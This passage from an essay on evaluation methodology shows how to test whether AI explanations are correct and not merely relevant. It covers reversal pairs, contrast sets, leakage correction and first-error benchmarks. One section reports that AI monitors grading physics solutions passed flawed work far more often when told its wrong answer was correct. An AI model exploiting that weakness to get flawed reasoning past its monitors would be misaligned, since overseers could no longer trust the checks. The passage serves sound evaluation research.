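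Users of *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, did prefer citations that were relevant and correctly matched to the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people penalized responses whose citations didn't match the reference list. Readers can see that mismatch in the response itself, but they have to open the SEC's bulletin to discover that it contradicts the claim about bonds.

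## Evaluation designs that separate relevance from correctness

A reader, an AI judge or an automatic score can look more or less accurate depending on which wrong explanations a test includes. Suppose a scorer accepts 95 of 100 correct explanations, 5 of 100 off-topic ones and 93 of 100 that are on-topic but reversed. On a test made up of the correct and off-topic explanations, it judges 95 + 95 = 190 of 200 correctly. If the reversed explanations replace the off-topic ones, it judges 95 + 7 = 102 of 200 correctly.

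| Wrong examples | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 95% | 3.29 | 0.00 |
| Reversed | 51% | 0.17 | -1.56 |

The scorer is the same in both rows, but its acceptance threshold looks neutral in one test and very lenient in the other. A test with equal numbers of off-topic and reversed examples would give an accuracy of 73%, which describes neither case. A published accuracy, d' or c therefore means little unless the developer also describes the wrong examples. Real tests can differ this much, as when Denamganaï compared true activation descriptions first with unrelated ones and then with single-claim rivals.

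### Crossing relevance with correctness

Comparing correct on-topic explanations with wrong off-topic ones changes relevance and correctness at the same time, so a good result could come from either. To separate them, a developer needs explanations of four kinds. For the bond question, they might be:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On topic | The old bond's coupon is less attractive than the new 5%, so its price falls. | The old bond's coupon is more attractive than the new 5%, so its price rises. |
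| Off topic | Gold doesn't rust, so old gold coins keep their shine. | Gold rusts quickly, so old gold coins lose their shine. |

The instruction in all four cells is to accept a text if its claims are true and its conclusion follows from them. Many readers will probably reject the true sentence about gold because it has nothing to do with bonds. The test is meant to measure that tendency.

Suppose the invented scorer's 100 off-topic explanations were all correct, and that it also accepts 5 of 100 wrong off-topic ones. On average, it then accepts 94% of on-topic explanations and 5% of off-topic ones, so relevance changes the acceptance rate by 89 percentage points. Correctness changes it by only 1 point, from an average of 49% for wrong explanations to 50% for correct ones.

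A search of preprints found no human study that tested all four combinations of relevance and correctness, though one may exist in psychology or medical journals, which the search did not cover. Some experiments varied one of the two. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) varied the kind of explanation and whether the AI's answer was correct, but not relevance. Correctness affected people's performance and their ratings of the explanations more than the kind of explanation did. *Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents* (2021) varied relevance but not correctness. Its control group read irrelevant explanations, such as "Alice should attend the first meeting because it is spring".

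The experiments on irrelevant neuroscience tested good and bad explanations with and without it, but the bad explanations were circular rather than false. In a study of AI judges, Cai and colleagues crossed the explanation's relevance with the correctness of the answer, not of the explanation.

### Building matched reversal pairs

The two on-topic cells matter most, because relevance can't separate them. If software already knows the right directions, as it does for SHAP tables, sign accuracy is enough. For other text, a developer can fill these cells with matched reversal pairs, using a protocol like this:

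1. Write a correct explanation for a question with a settled answer.
2. Reverse one relation, and change the later steps so that the text stays coherent.
3. Write a second pair for the opposite question, in which the other conclusion is correct.
4. Ask people who know the subject, but not which text is which, what answer each text supports. Drop the pair if they disagree.
5. Compare length and readability, and check that a simple classifier can't pick out the wrong texts from their wording.
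6. Show some readers one text at a time and ask whether they accept it. Show other readers both texts and ask which is correct.
7. Report both acceptance rates, along with d' and c.

Step 3 prevents readers from learning that "falls" is always the right answer. If the market rate drops to 1%, the one-year bond is worth 103/1.01 = 101.98, and the correct explanation becomes:

> New bonds now pay 1%, while this one still pays a 3% coupon. The gap makes the old bond more attractive to buyers, so its price rises.

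The second sentence is wrong when the market rate is 5% and right when it is 1%. Across the four texts, "more", "less", "rises" and "falls" each appear once in a correct explanation and once in a wrong one, so a classifier that only counts words can't do better than guessing.

Han and colleagues did some of this checking on a large scale for the flawed arguments in *RFEval*. OpenAI's o3 wrote each argument to lead to a particular wrong answer and added a note describing the flaw. GPT-5 then checked that the argument would lead a reader to exactly one wrong answer, that it was otherwise coherent, and that a non-expert could believe the flaw. This screening removed 1,313 of 8,499 items. Graduate students reviewed 70 of the remaining arguments, two students to each, and agreed on 85.5% of them. The arguments have no correct versions in nearly the same words, so a developer who wants matched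 pairs would still need to write those versions and check the style.

The forced choice in step 6 removes the acceptance threshold, since a reader who would accept both texts still has to pick one. Under the usual assumptions, the share of correct choices is Φ(d'/√2), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. For the invented scorer, this is Φ(0.17/√2), or about 55%.

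Seeing both texts makes the forced choice easier, because the difference between "less" and "more" shows the reader which relation to check. Someone who asks an AI model a question usually sees only one explanation. Readers who do well on the forced choice and have a low d' on single texts can recognize the error once they know where to look, but they overlook it in ordinary reading.

Pairs can test for three of the four failures: a reversed relation, a conclusion that contradicts its reasoning, and two reversals that cancel out. The developer has to write separate pairs for each failure, because a judge that catches one may miss another. Pairs can't test for the fourth, a true explanation that wasn't the model's reason, because its text contains no error.

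### How many pairs a test needs

With few pairs, a reader who can tell correct from reversed explanations may look no better than one who guesses. Suppose the reader would pick the correct text 60% of the time in the long run. The power of a test is the chance that it would distinguish this reader from one who guesses. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 - 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

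The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the significance level and the power. With 35 pairs, the number in Denamganaï's test, the power is only about 21%. The invented scorer would require distinguishing 55% from 50%, which takes about 783 pairs.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. If three pairs share a question and their results have a correlation of 0.2, the developer needs 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 times as many pairs, or about 272. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* has three solutions to each physics question, so it handles a similar problem by resampling whole questions instead of single solutions to calculate its intervals.

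### Contrast sets

A developer can also keep the topic fixed and change the question instead of the explanation. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the creators of a benchmark slightly alter its test questions, usually in ways that change the correct answer. Each original question and its altered versions form a contrast set. In the bond question, "the market rate rises from 3% to 5%" could become "falls from 3% to 1%". A model that answers "the price falls" whenever it reads about bonds and rates would get only the original right.

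Gardner and colleagues measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every question right, including the original. These are the scores on three of their ten datasets:

| Dataset | Original questions | Altered questions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM, arguments for and against claims | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb, sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| DROP, reasoning with numbers in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

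For DROP, the edits included changing "shortest" to "longest" and swapping the order of two events. The altered questions were about as hard for people as the originals on the two datasets in the table where people were also tested. People scored 91.5 on the original PERSPECTRUM questions and 90.3 on the altered ones, and their scores on IMDb were 94.3 and 93.9. The models tested date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current models.

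Contrast sets catch a reversed relation when it leads to a wrong answer. They can also catch a model that gives a true explanation but gets its answer from a cue. Suppose the prompt keeps the expert's remark that the price falls, but the market rate now drops. A model that copies the expert will answer "falls" and be wrong. Simulation tests can expose the same copying by changing the remark.

Contrast sets grade only answers, so they miss two reversals that cancel out and give the right answer whichever way the market rate moves. They also miss a conclusion that contradicts its reasoning if the final answer is right. If the final answer is wrong, they count an error but don't show where it came from. Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can show that a model fails but not that it has learned the right rule, since nobody can write every possible variation.

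### Withholding the conclusion

A developer can test the reasoning itself by deleting the conclusion and asking a reader to infer it from the rest of the explanation. The reversed bond explanation, without its ending, describes the gap as making the old bond "more attractive to buyers", so a reader should conclude that the price rises. The developer then compares the reader's conclusion with the correct answer and the model's answer.

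This test has two weaknesses. A reader who already knows that bond prices fall when rates rise may answer correctly whatever the text says. The text may also give away the answer without a reason, as in "Old bonds are cheaper after a rate rise." Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, developed a correction for both. In their test, a reader had to predict a model's answer from the question and the model's explanation. The correction works like this:

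1. The reader predicts the answer from the question alone, then from the question and explanation together. The gain is 1 if only the second prediction is right, -1 if only the first is right, and 0 otherwise.
2. The reader also predicts the answer from the explanation alone. If this prediction is right, the explanation counts as leaking.
3. The final score is the average of two averages, the mean gain for leaking explanations and the mean gain for the rest.

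Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the reader's accuracy from 70% to 95%, while the other 20 lower it from 70% to 65%. The ordinary average gain is

0.8 × 25 - 0.2 × 5 = +19 percentage points,

but the corrected score is only (25 - 5)/2 = +10.

Hase and colleagues mostly used a small language model as the reader. On CommonsenseQA questions, the explanations from one of their models looked as useful as human-written ones when judged by raw accuracy. The reader predicted the answer 92.3% of the time with the model's explanations and 90.1% with the human ones. After the correction, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored -1.3, with a 95% interval from about -5.4 to 2.7.

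Human ratings didn't reveal this difference. Crowd workers rated explanations from 1 to 5, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. An explanation's corrected score had little relation to its rating.

The correction has problems. By the language model's estimate, about 97% of the human explanations in one dataset leaked, so the remaining 3% counted for half of the final score. A good argument can also count as leaking because its conclusion is easy to derive. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a leaking explanation isn't necessarily a bad one.

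Their target was also the model's answer, right or wrong. To measure correctness, a developer would use the true answer instead. The test then catches reversed relations, because they lead the reader to the wrong conclusion. It also catches a conclusion that contradicts sound reasoning, because the reader reaches a different answer from the model's. It usually misses two reversals that cancel out and a true explanation that wasn't the model's reason, because in both cases the reader reaches the right answer.

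### Finding the first wrong step

Some benchmarks require a model to find the earliest error in a written solution, or to report that there isn't one. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. One problem is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses the formula cos θ = cos(180° - θ). The formula is relevant, but its right-hand side should have a minus sign. The solution therefore replaces cos 208°, which is about -0.88, with cos 28°, which is about +0.88. The rest of the algebra is fine.

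Only the first error counts, because it is often unclear whether later steps are wrong. For example, a calculation that starts from a false value can be done correctly and still give a false result.

These benchmarks can include flawed solutions with right answers. In *ProcessBench*, experts found an error in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers to grade-school problems, and in 51.8% of those on the hardest set. The solutions came from models available in 2024, so the rates may be different now.

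*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent scores for models tested on 350 olympiad-style proofs and 200 university-level ones. Binary accuracy is the share of proofs that a model correctly calls valid or invalid. Exact accuracy also requires the model to name the right step when the proof is invalid.

| Judge | Olympiad, binary | Olympiad, exact | University, binary | University, exact |
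|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 71.7% | 77.0% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with Lean | 93.7% | 81.4% | 92.5% | 84.5% |

On 16% of the olympiad proofs (88.3 - 72.3), GPT-5.4 correctly called the proof invalid but identified the wrong step as the error. Exact accuracy also includes valid proofs, which have no error to find, so it doesn't measure the share of errors a model locates.

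The last row uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model splits the proof into small claims and translates some of them for Lean to verify. But a translation can reverse an implication, in which case Lean verifies a claim that wasn't in the proof. Wang and colleagues therefore scored each translation for agreement with the original. When they relaxed the agreement requirement, exact accuracy on the olympiad proofs fell from 81.4% to 70.9%, slightly below GPT-5.4 without Lean.

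Errors are also hard to locate in the work of AI agents that use tools. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the best model, a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 identified the decisive wrong step 45.2% of the time, compared with 11.9% for random guessing.

The physics solutions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* were harder still. When they weren't shown the correct answer, the eight AI monitors flagged 61.9% of the flawed solutions on average but named the exact first error in only 26.1%. The strongest, Fable 5, flagged 72.6% of the flawed solutions and passed 96.1% of the sound ones, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two) of 0.844. A program that only compared final answers with the correct ones would have scored 0.888, but it would have missed every flawed solution with a right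 answer and located no errors.

A supplied answer can also mislead a monitor. The researchers told seven of the monitors that a flawed solution's wrong answer was correct. The monitors' flagging rate for these solutions was 39 percentage points lower than when they had no answer. Even when a monitor had previously named the exact error, it now passed the solution in 55.4% of cases. A test of reasoning should therefore include a condition in which the judge doesn't see the correct answer.

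First-error benchmarks can catch a reversed relation, a contradictory conclusion, or a right answer reached through wrong reasoning. They miss an explanation that is true but doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, because it contains no false step.

### Cues, natural errors and disputed answers

Artificial errors can leave cues unrelated to the reasoning, and models can learn these cues instead of the task. Gardner and colleagues cite a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where it does. Reversal pairs would have the same problem if their writers always made the wrong version by adding "not". Writing pairs for opposite questions removes the simplest cues, and starting from the wrong text in half of the pairs makes awkward edits a less reliable sign of the wrong version. Subtler cues may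 remain, but they usually make errors easier to find, so a poor result on reversal pairs is stronger evidence than a good one.

Inserted errors may also differ from the errors models really make, an objection Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 200 solutions by leading models to recent competition problems and had experts grade every step. GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 89.7% at judging whole solutions but 70.6% at finding the first error. Many weaker models marked nearly every step as correct. One specialized model had scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but scored only 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. Both benchmarks use natural errors, so the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the models that wrote the solutions also matter.

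Some failures are very hard to study using natural errors alone. Of the 237 physics solutions, 24 had a right answer but contained an error. In 22 of them, the solution later repaired the error, or the error didn't affect the answer. Only two reached the right answer without a valid argument. One of them answered a question about how a mute on a violin's bridge changes a resonance frequency. The model said "down" because an amplitude decreases. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the answer is right because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency. At a rate of 2 in 237, collecting 194 such cases would take about 23,000 solutions. The rate is very uncertain because it rests on two cases, but a developer will probably need constructed pairs to measure how well judges catch this failure, and a smaller set of natural errors to check that the result holds for those too.

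Experts don't always agree on what is wrong, even in physics and mathematics. The physics study closely reviewed 99 questions and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or physically defective. It dropped another question, about metal fatigue, because the answer depended on whether one assumed a limit of one million or ten million load cycles, both of which are standard. Human experts and a debate between two AI models agreed on the exact first error in only 51.4% of the solutions where both named one, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because too few annotators agreed. Discarding these cases makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes some of the hardest errors. A developer could instead keep them and report their results separately.

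Many questions about policy or ethics have no agreed answer, but it can still be clear which side a consideration supports. One argument in PERSPECTRUM is that school uniforms emphasize the social divisions they are supposed to remove. This counts against the claim that pupils should wear uniforms and in favour of the claim that schools should ban them, and people who disagree about uniforms can still agree on both points. A developer can therefore test whether an explanation correctly identifies which side each consideration supports, without knowing which conclusion is correct.
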